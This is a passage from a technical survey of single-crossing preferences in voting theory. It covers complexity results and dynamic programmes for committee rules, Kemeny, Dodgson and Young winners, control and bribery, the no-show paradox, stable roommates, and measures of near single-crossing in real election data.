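The assumption fails more mildly when voters belong to separate groups, such as young and old, and are single-crossing by income only within each group. *Majority voting and the single-crossing property when voters belong to separate groups* (2013) gives conditions under which one alternative still beats all others.

### Adding up and uncertainty

Voters often do not know what a policy will do. They then compare averages over possible outcomes, and averaging can destroy single-crossing. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, worked out exactly when it does. Suppose policy y brings a poor, a middle-income and a rich voter these gains over policy x:

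| | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a slump | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| In a boom | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

Each of the first two rows changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. In the average, the poor and rich voters prefer y and the middle voter prefers x.

The problem arises because the ratio of the loss in a slump to the gain in a boom rises from 1/2 for the poor voter to 3/2 for the middle one. If this ratio never rises along the line while one gain is negative and the other positive, then whenever the boom outweighs the slump for one voter, it does so for every later voter. Quah and Strulovici proved that this condition, which they call signed-ratio monotonicity, is necessary and sufficient for every weighted average of single-crossing functions to be single-crossing. Functions that increase along the line always satisfy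 it, because their sums also increase. This is why gains from successive steps could be added up in the argument about voting rules.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, connect single-crossing with attitudes to risk. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a sure outcome to a lottery, the second does too. If people are ordered from least to most risk-averse, then in every choice between a sure outcome and a lottery, those who prefer the lottery come first. They show that people can be ordered this way exactly when the utility differences between outcomes are single-crossing and satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

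Requiring single-crossing for all comparisons between lotteries is much more restrictive. Kartik and colleagues show that, if there is a lowest and a highest type, everyone's utility must then be a weighted average of those two types' utilities, after suitable rescaling, with more weight on the highest type's utility for higher types. The tax example meets this condition because the money a voter ends up with is linear in income, and averaging over uncertain tax rates and grants keeps it linear.

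Models of left-right politics often violate single-crossing when voters choose between lotteries. Suppose a voter at position θ suffers a loss from outcome a equal to the squared distance, (a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ². When we subtract the expected losses from two lotteries, the θ² terms cancel, so the difference is linear in θ and changes sign at most once. Kartik and colleagues prove that, among losses that are powers of the distance, only the square guarantees this for every pair of lotteries.

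If voters' losses are the fourth power of their distance from the outcome, their preferences over lotteries may not be single-crossing in the order of their positions. Let lottery X give 0 with probability 0.8 and −2 and 2 with probability 0.1 each, and let lottery Y give −1 or 1 with equal probability. A voter at 0 has an expected loss of 3.2 from X and 1 from Y, and so prefers Y. Voters at −2 and 2 each have an expected loss of 38.4 from X and 41 from Y, and so prefer X.

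Reordering the voters does not make the profile single-crossing if the sure outcomes −2, 0 and 2 are also on the ballot. Only the voter at −2 prefers −2 to 0, only the voter at 2 prefers 2 to 0, and the voter at 0 ranks the two lotteries differently from the other two voters. The three voters therefore form a gamma configuration, although their preferences over sure outcomes are single-crossing.

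## Which hard voting problems become easy on single-crossing profiles?

Several voting problems that are NP-hard in general have fast algorithms on single-crossing profiles. They include choosing a committee under the Chamberlin-Courant rule and finding the winners under the rules of Kemeny, Dodgson and Young. Finding Kemeny winners quickly doesn't require knowing the voter order, because the majority relation has no cycles whenever such an order exists. The committee algorithms take the order as input. Elkind and colleagues point out that many algorithms for restricted profiles do the same, and this is the main practical reason for computing an order.

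### The Chamberlin-Courant rule

In 1983 John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed choosing a committee of k members that minimises voters' total dissatisfaction. A voter's dissatisfaction is the number of alternatives they rank above their favourite committee member, so it is 0 if their first choice is on the committee. An egalitarian version instead minimises the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied voter.

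The rule suits tasks such as electing a student assembly or choosing films for a flight, where each passenger watches only one. Trying every committee soon becomes impractical, since there are more than ten billion ways to choose 10 films out of 50.

On a single-crossing profile, each committee member represents a consecutive block of voters in the single-crossing order. The algorithm in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (Skowron, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2013) relies on this fact.

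**Lemma.** For any committee and any single-crossing voter order, the voters who share a favourite committee member form an interval, and these intervals appear in the order in which the first voter ranks the members.

*Proof.* The committee acts as a menu, and in a single-crossing order the people who choose the same alternative from a menu form an interval. If earlier voters choose x and later ones y, the first voter prefers x to y, because support switches only once. ∎

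Choosing a committee therefore amounts to cutting the line into at most k blocks and giving each block one member. Number the alternatives as the first voter ranks them. Let A(i, j, t) be the smallest total dissatisfaction of the first i voters with at most t members from the first j alternatives. Then

A(i, j, t) = min { A(i, j − 1, t), min over h < i of [A(h, j − 1, t − 1) + D(h, i, j)] },

where D(h, i, j) is the total dissatisfaction of voters h + 1 to i if alternative j serves them all. Either alternative j is not on the committee, or it serves the last block, which starts just after some voter h. A method that fills in a table of smaller problems in this way is called a dynamic programme.

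In the running example the voter order is V1 (cab), V4 (cba), V2 (bca), V3 (bac), and the first voter ranks the alternatives c, a, b. Each voter's dissatisfaction with each alternative is:

| | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| V4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| V2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| V3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 3 |

For k = 1 the only block is the whole line, so b and c tie with a total of 3. For k = 2, suppose first that b is on the committee and serves the last block:

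| Voters served by b | Their total | Best member for the others | Their total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, V4, V2, V3 | 3 | none needed | 0 | 3 |
| V4, V2, V3 | 1 | c | 0 | 1 |
| V2, V3 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| V3 | 0 | c | 1 | 1 |

Without b, the best committee is {a, c}, with a total of 2. The winner is {b, c}, which gives every voter their first choice. A program that took the voters in the listed order V1, V2, V3, V4 would report a total of 1, because c should serve V1 and V4, who are at opposite ends of that order.

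### Faster committee algorithms

The table has nmk entries, and each one requires trying up to n cut points, so the method takes O(n²mk) steps. Constantinescu and Elkind (2020), in *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited*, removed the search over cut points by storing a second number. Let E(i, j, t) be the smallest total when alternative j serves voter i, and let d(i, j) be voter i's dissatisfaction with j. Written from the left end of the line, their recurrence is

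E(i, j, t) = d(i, j) + min { E(i − 1, j, t), A(i − 1, j − 1, t − 1) },
A(i, j, t) = min { A(i, j − 1, t), E(i, j, t) }.

Voter i either joins the previous voter's block or starts a new one. This takes O(nmk) steps. With 1,000 voters, 100 alternatives and 10 seats, the number of steps falls from about a billion to about a million. Merging identical ballots first reduces the work further, because voters with the same ranking share a favourite committee member.

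For large committees, Constantinescu and Elkind look for a minimum-weight path from 0 to n with exactly k steps. A step from i to j covers the block of voters i + 1 to j, and its weight is that block's dissatisfaction with its best single member. They proved that on a single-crossing profile, the total weight of two overlapping blocks is at most the total weight of their union and their overlap. In the running example, the block V1, V4, V2 and the block V4, V2, V3 each have weight 1, for a total of 2. Their union, all four voters, has weight 3, and their overlap, V4 and V2, has weight 1, for a total of 4.

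Known path algorithms use this inequality. If dissatisfaction is the number of alternatives ranked above the representative, they take O(nm log(nm)) steps for any number of seats, which is nearly linear in the size of the ballots.

### When pairs may cross three times

The block structure can fail when profiles are only nearly single-crossing. Misra, Sonar and Vaidyanathan proved in *On the complexity of Chamberlin-Courant on Nearly Structured Profiles* (2017) that the egalitarian version is NP-hard on profiles in which the preference between two alternatives may switch up to three times along the line.

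The proof encodes the NP-hard problem of deciding whether N variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable gets two alternatives, one for true and one for false. The committee has N seats, and every voter must have a committee member among their top three alternatives.

1. For each variable there are N + 1 voters. Each ranks a dummy alternative of their own first, followed by the variable's two alternatives. N seats cannot hold N + 1 dummies, so the committee must contain one of the two alternatives.
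2. This holds for all N variables, so the committee contains exactly one alternative for each and no dummies. It therefore describes a choice of true or false for every variable.
3. For each clause, one voter ranks the alternatives for its three parts on top. This voter finds a member there exactly when the clause holds.

A fast algorithm for such committees would therefore solve the logic problem. *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections*, by Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, shows that the Chamberlin-Courant rule is still easy when each pair of candidates switches order at most twice, whatever the dissatisfaction scores. This covers the egalitarian version too, because one can score a voter 0 if their representative is good enough and 1 otherwise, then check whether a total of 0 is possible. The egalitarian version is therefore easy with at most two switches per pair and hard with three. Misra and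 colleagues left open the three-switch complexity of the original version, which minimises the total.

### Monroe's rule stays hard

Under the Chamberlin-Courant rule, one committee member may serve most of the voters and another only a handful. Burt Monroe's rule (1995) requires every member to serve the same number of voters, up to rounding. Voters therefore cannot always be assigned their favourite member of the committee, so the proof that each member serves a consecutive block of voters no longer works.

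The following is a small version of an example from Skowron and colleagues. Four voters, in single-crossing order, have the rankings dbca, dcba, dcab and dacb, and there are two seats. Every voter ranks d first, but d can serve only two of them, so the total is at least 2. Reaching 2 requires c to serve the two middle voters and d the two at the ends. If each member must serve a block of consecutive voters, the best total is 3. With more alternatives, the gap between the two totals grows without limit.

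Monroe's rule, with the same way of counting dissatisfaction, is NP-hard on single-crossing profiles. The main trick in the proof is to surround each alternative with large sets of dummies, so that it can move up and down the ballots freely. Some dummies overtake the alternative to push it down, and others fall behind it to lift it up. No dummy has to pass it twice, so the profile remains single-crossing even though the alternative's positions follow those in an arbitrary profile.

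The egalitarian version is easy if the single-crossing profile is also narcissistic. If an earlier voter and a later voter have representatives in the wrong order, judged by the first voter's ranking, swapping the representatives never reduces the lower of the two voters' satisfaction levels. Repeated swaps therefore produce blocks, and a dynamic programme finds the committee in O(nm²k) steps. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed the egalitarian version on general single-crossing profiles as open. Chen, Hatschka and Simola showed in *Efficient Algorithms for Monroe and CC Rules in Multi-Winner Elections* that Monroe's rule takes polynomial time for single-crossing approval ballots.

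### Committees that large groups accept

Another goal is to choose a committee that no large group would want to change. Here a group is large if it has at least q voters, where q is the smallest whole number greater than n/(k + 1). A committee is locally stable if there is no large group whose voters all prefer the same outsider to every member. With one seat, this means that no majority prefers another candidate to the winner, so Condorcet's three rankings have no locally stable committee.

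On a single-crossing profile, the favourites of the voters in positions q, 2q, 3q and so on always form a committee for which no q voters all prefer the same outsider to every member. There are at most k of these favourites, and any spare seats can go to anybody. Suppose that q voters all preferred an outsider x to every member. The voter in position q prefers their own favourite, a member, to x, so the voters who prefer x to that favourite all stand on one side of position q. The same holds for positions 2q, 3q and so on. The q voters would therefore all have to stand before the first of these positions, between two neighbouring ones, or after the last, and each of these stretches contains at most q − 1 voters.

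*The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) proves local stability for such evenly spaced committees. It also shows that when the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's k best alternatives, which it calls the centrist committee, are stable in another sense: every member beats every outsider by a majority. This follows directly from the middle voter being representative.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) studies choosing a committee by lottery when preferences are single-peaked or satisfy a generalisation of single-peakedness. The aim is for both the selection probabilities and every committee the lottery can produce to be fair to each group in proportion to its size. Even on single-peaked profiles, exact fairness of the probabilities can conflict with a weak fairness requirement on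 the committees.

They get close by arranging the draws along the axis. Each alternative gets a stretch of a line as long as its selection probability, and the lottery picks the alternatives at a random starting point and at every whole step after it. If five alternatives each have probability 2/5 and there are two seats, a starting point of 0.1 selects the first and third alternatives, which lie at 0.1 and 1.1. With suitable probabilities, every committee drawn this way is fair in the strong sense up to one extra seat. The guarantee covers narcissistic single-crossing profiles, since they are single-peaked, but not the running example.

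### The rules of Kemeny, Dodgson and Young

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots. On each pair of alternatives, any ranking disagrees with at least as many voters as the minority contains, so a ranking that sides with the majority on every pair is the best possible. With an odd number of voters in a single-crossing order, the middle voter's ranking does this. With an even number, the best rankings are those that agree with every strict majority, including the rankings of both middle voters. In the running example, the best rankings are cba and bca, each with a total distance of 4.

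Many other rules choose the alternative that beats all others whenever there is one. On a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, they all choose the middle voter's favourite. They can differ only when the number of voters is even and the two middle voters have different favourites.

Charles Dodgson proposed choosing the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in the ballots to beat every other alternative. In the running example, b and c tie, and both beat a by three votes to one. One swap is enough for c (V2 votes cba instead of bca) or for b (V4 votes bca). Alternative a needs four swaps because it lacks two votes against each rival, so Dodgson's winners are b and c. Elkind and colleagues report that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a fast algorithm in 2020 for computing Dodgson's winners on single-crossing profiles. In 2022 it was still open whether every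 alternative's Dodgson score, the number of swaps it needs, can also be computed quickly.

Peyton Young's rule counts the fewest voters who must be removed to leave an alternative unbeaten. In a stricter variant, the alternative must beat every other. On a single-crossing profile, the strict score follows from the order of the voters. Suppose B voters rank x first, with L voters to their left and R to their right. The nearest voter on the left prefers some y to x, and the block prefers x to y, so all L voters prefer y to x. The same argument works on the right, so x beats every other alternative exactly when L and R are each less than half of all voters.

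If L is too large, the smallest fix is to remove L − B − R + 1 voters from the left. For example, with 600 voters on the left, 101 in the block and 300 on the right, this removes 200 voters. In the running example, the strict score is 1 for both b and c, and infinite for a, which nobody ranks first.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer showed that only some of these problems stay easy if each pair of candidates may cross twice. Young's scores can still be computed in polynomial time, but any pattern of majorities can occur, and Kemeny's rule is NP-hard again.

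### Control, bribery and staying at home

An organiser who can exclude voters may want to know the fewest exclusions that make x win. Researchers call such interference "control". If the winner must beat every other alternative, this number is the strict Young score, so the calculation above also solves this problem. According to Elkind and colleagues, Magiera and Faliszewski (2017) studied control by adding and deleting voters and alternatives in single-crossing elections, under this rule and under plurality, where the alternative with the most first places wins. Several of these problems are NP-hard in general but take polynomial time on single-crossing profiles.

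Bribery problems in which the price depends on how much a voter changes their ballot can also be solved in polynomial time on both single-peaked and single-crossing profiles. This holds for plurality, for rules that pick the alternative that beats all others, and for the Borda rule, which gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. These results are unwelcome to anyone who hopes that computational difficulty protects elections.

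Elkind and colleagues' results on groups who submit false ballots together are for single-peaked profiles. With weighted voters, the problem is easy under the veto rule, where the alternative with the fewest last places wins, but NP-complete under the Borda rule. The complexity for Borda elections with equally weighted voters and three or more manipulators was unsettled in 2022.

The no-show paradox occurs when a group of voters gets a winner they all prefer by not voting. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) shows that this cannot happen on single-crossing profiles under a rule that picks an unbeaten alternative. Suppose a wins, and some voters who prefer b to a then abstain. Among the remaining voters, a beats b. Their profile is still single-crossing, so it has an unbeaten alternative, and the rule picks one, which cannot be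 b. The argument needs the rule to choose an unbeaten alternative even when ties leave no outright winner, and not every rule of this family does.

The single transferable vote does not provide this protection. It repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to each voter's next remaining choice. Suppose four voters have the ranking abc, three have bac and four have cba. This profile is single-crossing in the order given.

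- If everyone votes, b goes out first with three votes. Its votes pass to a, who beats c by seven to four.
- If two of the cba voters stay at home, c has only two votes and goes out first. Its votes pass to b, who beats a by five to four.

The two absent voters gain because they rank a last. Alternative b is the middle voter's favourite and would have won from the start under any rule that picks the alternative that beats all others.

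In Mohsin's simulations, such opportunities arose in up to about 95 percent of single-peaked profiles with nine alternatives under one sampling method. They were less common on single-crossing profiles, partly because many of these have an alternative that comes first in at least half of the rankings. An alternative with a majority of first places wins immediately, and absences among its opponents only help it. Determining which alternatives can win under some way of breaking ties between eliminations is NP-hard in general, and Elkind and colleagues knew of no result for single-peaked or single-crossing profiles.

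### Sharing rooms

In the roommate problem, an even number of people rank one another. In some groups, every possible pairing leaves two people who would rather live with each other than with their own roommates, so no pairing is stable. If the profile is single-crossing and everyone ranks themselves first, a stable pairing always exists and is easy to find.

Such a profile is single-peaked, so everyone's preferred roommate is a neighbour on the axis. The person at the left end prefers the neighbour on the right, and the person at the right end prefers the neighbour on the left, so somewhere along the axis two neighbours must prefer each other. The algorithm pairs them, removes them, and repeats with the rest, who still form a profile of the same kind. Nobody in the first pair wants to leave, so nobody in the second pair can leave to join them, and the same argument covers each later pair.

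For example, if a, b, c and d have the rankings abcd, bcda, cbda and dcba, then b and c are each other's first choice of roommate and share a room, which leaves a and d to share the other. Both a and d would rather live with b or c, but neither b nor c would switch.

Bartholdi and Trick's 1986 argument is of this kind and uses only the single-peaked structure. Without ties, the roommate problem can be solved quickly for arbitrary rankings, so the structure mainly guarantees that a solution exists and makes it faster to find. If people may both rank roommates as tied and refuse some of them, the problem is NP-complete, and *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (2019) shows that it remains so when preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing.

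## Do real elections pass the test, and what can be done when they nearly do?

Real elections are almost never exactly single-crossing, and in most of those that are, the voters barely disagree. A program can measure how close a profile is to single-crossing, for example by finding the fewest voters whose removal would make it pass the test. Some such measures can be computed in polynomial time, while others are NP-hard to compute.

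### What the data show

Jaeckle, Peters and Elkind (2018), in *On Recognising Nearly Single-Crossing Preferences*, state in passing, without giving counts, that no profile in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, is single-crossing. Boehmer and Schaar give more detail in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. They gathered 7,582 elections and analysed twelve datasets. Most of the "voters" are things other than people, such as one week's ranking of tennis players, one stage of the Tour de France or one indicator of the quality of life in cities. From each dataset they drew 500 samples, each with 15 alternatives and 30 ballots.

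Of these 6,000 samples, 138 (2.3 percent) are single-crossing. These are also the only samples without a gamma configuration. All 138 come from weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, the dataset in which the ballots differ least:

| Dataset | Average swap distance between ballots | Pairs on which any ballots disagree, out of 105 | Single-crossing samples, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
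| Fighters, by week | 4.4 | 11.4 | 138 |
| Songs in one country, by day | 8.9 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Tennis players, by week | 15.4 | 43.9 | 0 |
| Songs on one day, by country | 32.1 | 89.8 | 0 |
| Cities, by indicator | 49.2 | 104.9 | 0 |

In the 138 samples that pass, an average of only 6.5 percent of the pairs, or about 7 out of 105, switch anywhere along the line. The passing samples are also not independent, because all 500 samples of fighters come from 31 series of weekly rankings.

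One alternative beats every other in pairwise majority votes in 86 percent of all samples, a far larger share than are single-crossing. Only 383 samples are value-restricted, so even this weaker condition explains few of these cases.

### Why random profiles fail

Suppose each voter picks a ranking at random, independently of the others, with all m! rankings equally likely. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved a general bound for properties defined by forbidden configurations, provided that one of the configurations has only two voters. The first voter can have any of the m! rankings, but each other voter must avoid the forbidden pattern together with the first. At most c^m rankings do so, where the constant c depends only on the size of the pattern. At most m! · c^((n−1)m) of the (m!)^n profiles therefore have the property, which is a fraction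 of at most

(c^m / m!)^(n−1).

This tends to 0 as m grows, because m! outgrows c^m.

The bound applies to single-peakedness but not to single-crossing, because any profile of two voters is single-crossing and the smallest forbidden configuration has three voters. Jaeckle and colleagues cite the bound for both properties, but Lackner and Lackner left open how likely single-crossing profiles are.

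Counting the largest single-crossing collections gives a bound anyway, since every single-crossing profile takes its rankings from one of them. For three, four and five alternatives there are 6, 192 and 46,080 such collections, with 4, 7 and 11 rankings each. The chance that n random voters form a single-crossing profile is therefore at most

6 · (4/6)^n, 192 · (7/24)^n and 46,080 · (11/120)^n.

For three alternatives, the hexagon of rankings also gives the exact number of single-crossing profiles, which is 6(4^n − 3^n) − 3(2^n − 2) out of 6^n. The chances fall quickly:

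| Voters | 3 alternatives (exact) | 4 alternatives (at most) | 5 alternatives (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 556 | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 10^16 |

For 30 voters and 15 alternatives, the size of Boehmer and Schaar's samples, the same bound is below 10^−210.

This bound doesn't help with few voters and many alternatives, because the number of collections is too large, but a simpler argument works. If we divide the alternatives into separate pairs, each of three random voters has a 1/4 chance of disagreeing with both of the others on any one pair. A voter in the middle can never do this, so the chance that at least one of the three can be in the middle is at most 3 · (3/4)^(m/2) for even m. With 40 alternatives, this is below 1 percent.

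Profiles are much more likely to pass when voters influence one another. Lackner and Lackner also study an urn that starts with one ball for each of the m! possible rankings. Each voter draws a ball, returns it and adds a number of copies of it, for example m!. The second voter then has a more than 1/2 chance of drawing the first voter's ranking. If that happens, the third has a more than 2/3 chance of drawing it too, and so on. The probability that all n voters agree, and the profile therefore passes, is more than 1/n, which is over 3 percent for 30 voters. A profile can thus pass because its voters are alike, even if there is no meaningful line behind their preferences.

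### One voter too many

Cohen, Elkind and Lakhani (2019), in *Single-Crossing Implementation*, call the single-crossing property "very fragile". Their example is how four British newspapers viewed Brexit in 2019. The options were the prime minister's deal (D), leaving with no deal (N), and postponing or cancelling Brexit (R). Going from the political left to the right, The Guardian ranked them RDN, The Times DRN, The Sun DNR and The Daily Telegraph NDR. This profile is single-crossing.

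Suppose a fifth paper ranks the options NRD. Its ranking, The Guardian's (RDN) and The Sun's (DNR) follow the same pattern as Condorcet's three rankings, so no order of the five papers is single-crossing. Deleting the fifth paper makes the profile single-crossing again.

The voter deletion distance is the smallest number of voters whose removal leaves a single-crossing profile. Bredereck and colleagues showed in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) how to compute it, and the method takes O(n³m²) steps. It tries each voter as the first in the line and lists the pairs on which every other voter disagrees with that one. Starting with The Guardian, the lists are:

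| Paper | Ranking | Pairs on which it disagrees with The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | RDN | none |
| The Times | DRN | {D, R} |
| The Sun | DNR | {D, R}, {N, R} |
| The Daily Telegraph | NDR | {D, R}, {N, R}, {D, N} |
| Fifth paper | NRD | {N, R}, {D, N} |

An order is single-crossing exactly when each list contains the one before it, so the program looks for the longest sequence of this kind. Here that sequence consists of the four original papers.

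Starting with The Times gives another sequence of four, namely The Times, The Sun, The Daily Telegraph and the fifth paper. Deleting The Guardian therefore works just as well. The distance is 1 either way, but we cannot tell from it which paper is the odd one out.

Most of Boehmer and Schaar's samples are much further from being single-crossing. Only a quarter can be made single-crossing by removing at most 17 of the 30 voters, and half by removing at most 20. Even these figures overstate how close the samples are, because the samples contain repeated ballots. Some datasets have only about a dozen different ballots per election, so the ten voters who remain may have just four different rankings among them.

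### Which distances are easy to compute

Programs can also change a profile in other ways. The known results are as follows:

| Permitted change | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Delete as few voters as possible | O(n³m²) steps |
| Delete as few alternatives as possible | NP-complete |
| Split the voters into two single-crossing groups | O(n⁴m²) steps |
| Split the voters into three or more such groups | open in 2018 |
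| Split the alternatives into k groups, for any fixed k ≥ 3 | NP-complete |
| Make at most k neighbour swaps in each ranking | polynomial for each fixed k, NP-complete if k can vary |
| Make as few swaps as possible in total | NP-complete |

For single-peakedness, the first two results are reversed. Deleting alternatives is easy and deleting voters is NP-complete.

Finding the fewest alternatives to delete is computationally hard, but the finite list of forbidden configurations makes an approximation possible. An algorithm can repeatedly find a forbidden configuration and delete all of its alternatives (at most six) until none is left. Any solution must delete at least one alternative from each configuration found, so this algorithm deletes at most six times as many as necessary. In the data, about 28 percent of samples pass once at most 6 of the 15 alternatives are removed, and about 56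 percent once at most 10 are.

Merging alternatives loses less information than deleting them. Suppose every voter ranks the designs for a park next to one another, and likewise the designs for a library. A program can then treat each set as one alternative. Elkind and colleagues report an O(nm³) algorithm that finds the smallest k for which merging such sets, each with at most k alternatives, makes the profile single-crossing.

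#### Splitting the voters into two groups

A profile may fail because it mixes two communities, each of which is single-crossing on its own. The algorithm by Jaeckle and colleagues looks for such a split by trying every pair of voters as the first voters of the two groups. For each first voter, it lists the pairs of candidates on which each of the other voters disagrees with that first voter, then compares the lists. If neither of two voters' lists contains the other, the two cannot both be in that first voter's group.

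Each voter has a variable that is true if the voter is in group 1 and false if the voter is in group 2. Every condition then requires that two variables are either "not both true" or "not both false". This is a 2SAT problem, which a program can solve in linear time.

For example, suppose six voters hold the six different rankings of a, b and c, and abc and cba are the first voters of groups 1 and 2. Then acb disagrees with abc on {b, c}; cab on {b, c} and {a, c}; bac on {a, b}; and bca on {a, b} and {a, c}. Group 1 therefore cannot contain acb or cab together with bac or bca. Comparing the rankings with cba rules out the same four combinations for group 2. One solution puts abc, acb and cab in group 1 and cba, bca and bac in group 2, and both groups are single-crossing.

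With three groups, the conditions would involve three variables, and solving such systems is NP-complete in general. This shows only that the method stops working, not that splitting into three groups is hard.

#### Why splitting the alternatives is hard

To show that splitting the alternatives is hard, Jaeckle and colleagues encode graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a network with k colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. This is NP-complete for every k ≥ 3. The proof constructs a profile as follows:

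1. Each point becomes an alternative.
2. Each link adds two blocks of 2k dummy alternatives. One set of voters ranks the dummies so that any three from the same block produce a delta configuration. No group can therefore contain three dummies from one block. There are k groups, so each must contain exactly two.
3. For each link between points p and q, four further voters show all four combinations of opinion on two questions: whether p is better than the first block, and whether q is better than the second.

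If p and q were in the same group, that group would also contain a dummy from each block, and the four voters would form a delta configuration. Linked points must therefore be in different groups, so every valid split gives a colouring. Conversely, Jaeckle and colleagues show how to turn a colouring into a split, with a single-crossing voter order for each group. A fast algorithm for splitting alternatives would thus also solve the colouring problem.

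#### Correcting small errors

Swaps suit profiles in which voters made small mistakes. In the newspaper example, one swap turns the fifth paper's NRD into NDR and makes the profile single-crossing. Jaeckle and colleagues consider swapping fairer than deletion, which ignores some voters.

Their algorithm uses the fact that k swaps change a voter's distance from the first voter by at most k. Voters whose distances differ by more than 2k therefore cannot change order, so the program only has to coordinate the corrections of voters at similar distances. The bound on its running time contains the factor (nm)^(8k³ + 2k²), whose exponent is 10 for one swap per voter and 72 for two. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, but the bound is too large to show that the algorithm is practical.

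### When the order is fixed

Fixing the voter order in advance, as economic models do, changes which profiles pass or nearly pass the test. Suppose a left-wing newspaper ranks the Brexit options NDR, as The Daily Telegraph does. If we can choose the order, we can put the two papers next to each other, and the profile passes. If the papers must be ordered by their politics, the profile fails, because these two prefer N to D while the three papers between them prefer D to N.

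Deleting voters remains easy with a fixed order, because the program only has to consider sequences that follow that order. For alternatives, Cohen and colleagues draw a network that links two alternatives if the preference between them switches more than once along the fixed order. A set of alternatives is single-crossing in that order exactly when it contains no linked pair. Every network can arise this way, from at most 2m + 1 voters. Deleting the fewest alternatives therefore means finding the largest set without links, which is NP-hard, and splitting alternatives into groups is again the colouring problem. A split into two groups is easy to find if one exists, and both the deletion and splitting problems take polynomial time when there are at most three voters.

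### What a failure means for economic models

These results provide little evidence for or against models of taxation or local services, because few of the "voters" in the data are people with incomes and a stake in the policy being chosen. Some are sports rankings, for example. Even in a survey about tax rates, failing the exact test would be weak evidence against the model, because a few mistakes can cause a failure.

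Suppose 2,000 people rank a high, a medium and a zero tax rate (h, q and z). Their true rankings are hqz (400 people), qhz (500), qzh (700) and zqh (400), which form a single-crossing profile. Each person has a 1 percent chance of accidentally swapping two neighbouring alternatives, with the top and bottom pairs equally likely. If any of the 800 people whose true ranking is hqz or zqh swaps the bottom pair, the ballot becomes hzq or zhq, and the profile is no longer single-crossing. The chance that none of them swaps the bottom pair is 0.995^800, or about 2 percent, so the profile fails the test about 98 percent of the time.

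The model's prediction about majorities still holds. The true majority relation is qzh, and its closest vote is 1,100 to 900, so about 20 mistakes cannot change it. In the newspaper example too, the deal (D) beats both other options with or without the fifth paper.

A trait can also explain most, but not all, of the differences between rankings. In the tennis data, the correlation between the number of weeks separating two rankings and their swap distance is 0.93. A pair of players changes places 1.31 times on average, compared with 4.43 times if the weeks are shuffled. Time therefore orders these rankings well, yet none of the 500 tennis samples is single-crossing. In the Formula 1 data, where each race is a voter, the correlation with time is only 0.03, and shuffling the races makes almost no difference. None of the Formula 1 samples is single-crossing either, so the exact test does not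 distinguish the two cases.

The deletion distance can distinguish a profile with a few stray ballots from one with no underlying order of voters. In the tax survey, about four ballots fall outside the original four rankings, so deleting about 0.2 percent of the voters makes the profile single-crossing. But if the residents who judge park and library designs are split evenly among the four combinations of preferences, all the supporters of one combination must be deleted, which is a quarter of the town.

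## Can the test be extended to incomplete rankings, trees and circles?

The test can be extended to all three, but with some limits. Incomplete ballots leave blanks in the voter-by-pair matrix. Deciding whether the blanks can be filled to make the profile single-crossing is NP-complete in general, though easy for approval ballots. A program can quickly recognise profiles whose voters fit on a tree or a circle instead of a line. Majority cycles remain impossible on a tree but can occur on a circle.

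### Blanks in the matrix

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences* that most datasets in PrefLib contain incomplete ballots. They assume that each voter has a full ranking but reveals only part of it, and ask whether the full rankings could be single-crossing.

If a voter does not compare a and b, the entries under (a, b) and (b, a) are both blank. The blanks must be filled so that the ones in every column are consecutive, the two entries have opposite values, and each row describes a ranking. With complete rankings, the last condition holds automatically, so the test can ignore it. Terzopoulou and colleagues report that deciding whether the blanks in a 0-1 matrix can be filled to give it the consecutive ones property is NP-complete, even when the rows need not describe rankings.

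An example by Elkind and colleagues shows why the condition on rows matters. Four voters compare only some of the alternatives a, b and c:

| Voter | Stated preference | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | a | b | a |
| 2 | c over b | | c | |
| 3 | b over a | b | | |
| 4 | a over c | | | a |

In this order, no pair switches more than once, so the missing preferences on each pair can be filled in separately. But voter 4 must prefer b to a, because support has already switched from a to b, and must prefer c to b for the same reason. Voter 4 would then rank c above a, which contradicts their ballot.

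Swapping voters 3 and 4 solves the problem, with the rankings abc, acb, acb and cba. Elkind and colleagues rule out this swap by adding three alternatives that the voters rank def, edf, efd and fed. These rankings allow only the original voter order and its reverse, so no order works, although each pair still looks fine.

### Filling the blanks when the order is known

This conflict cannot occur if the ballots are rankings with ties. The 2015 paper proved this for ballots that rank only a voter's top alternatives and listed the general case of ties as open. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove it for all rankings with ties, using what they describe as a streamlined version of an argument by Elkind and colleagues. The rule fills each blank with the opinion of the nearest earlier voter who compares the two alternatives or, if there is none, the first later voter who does.

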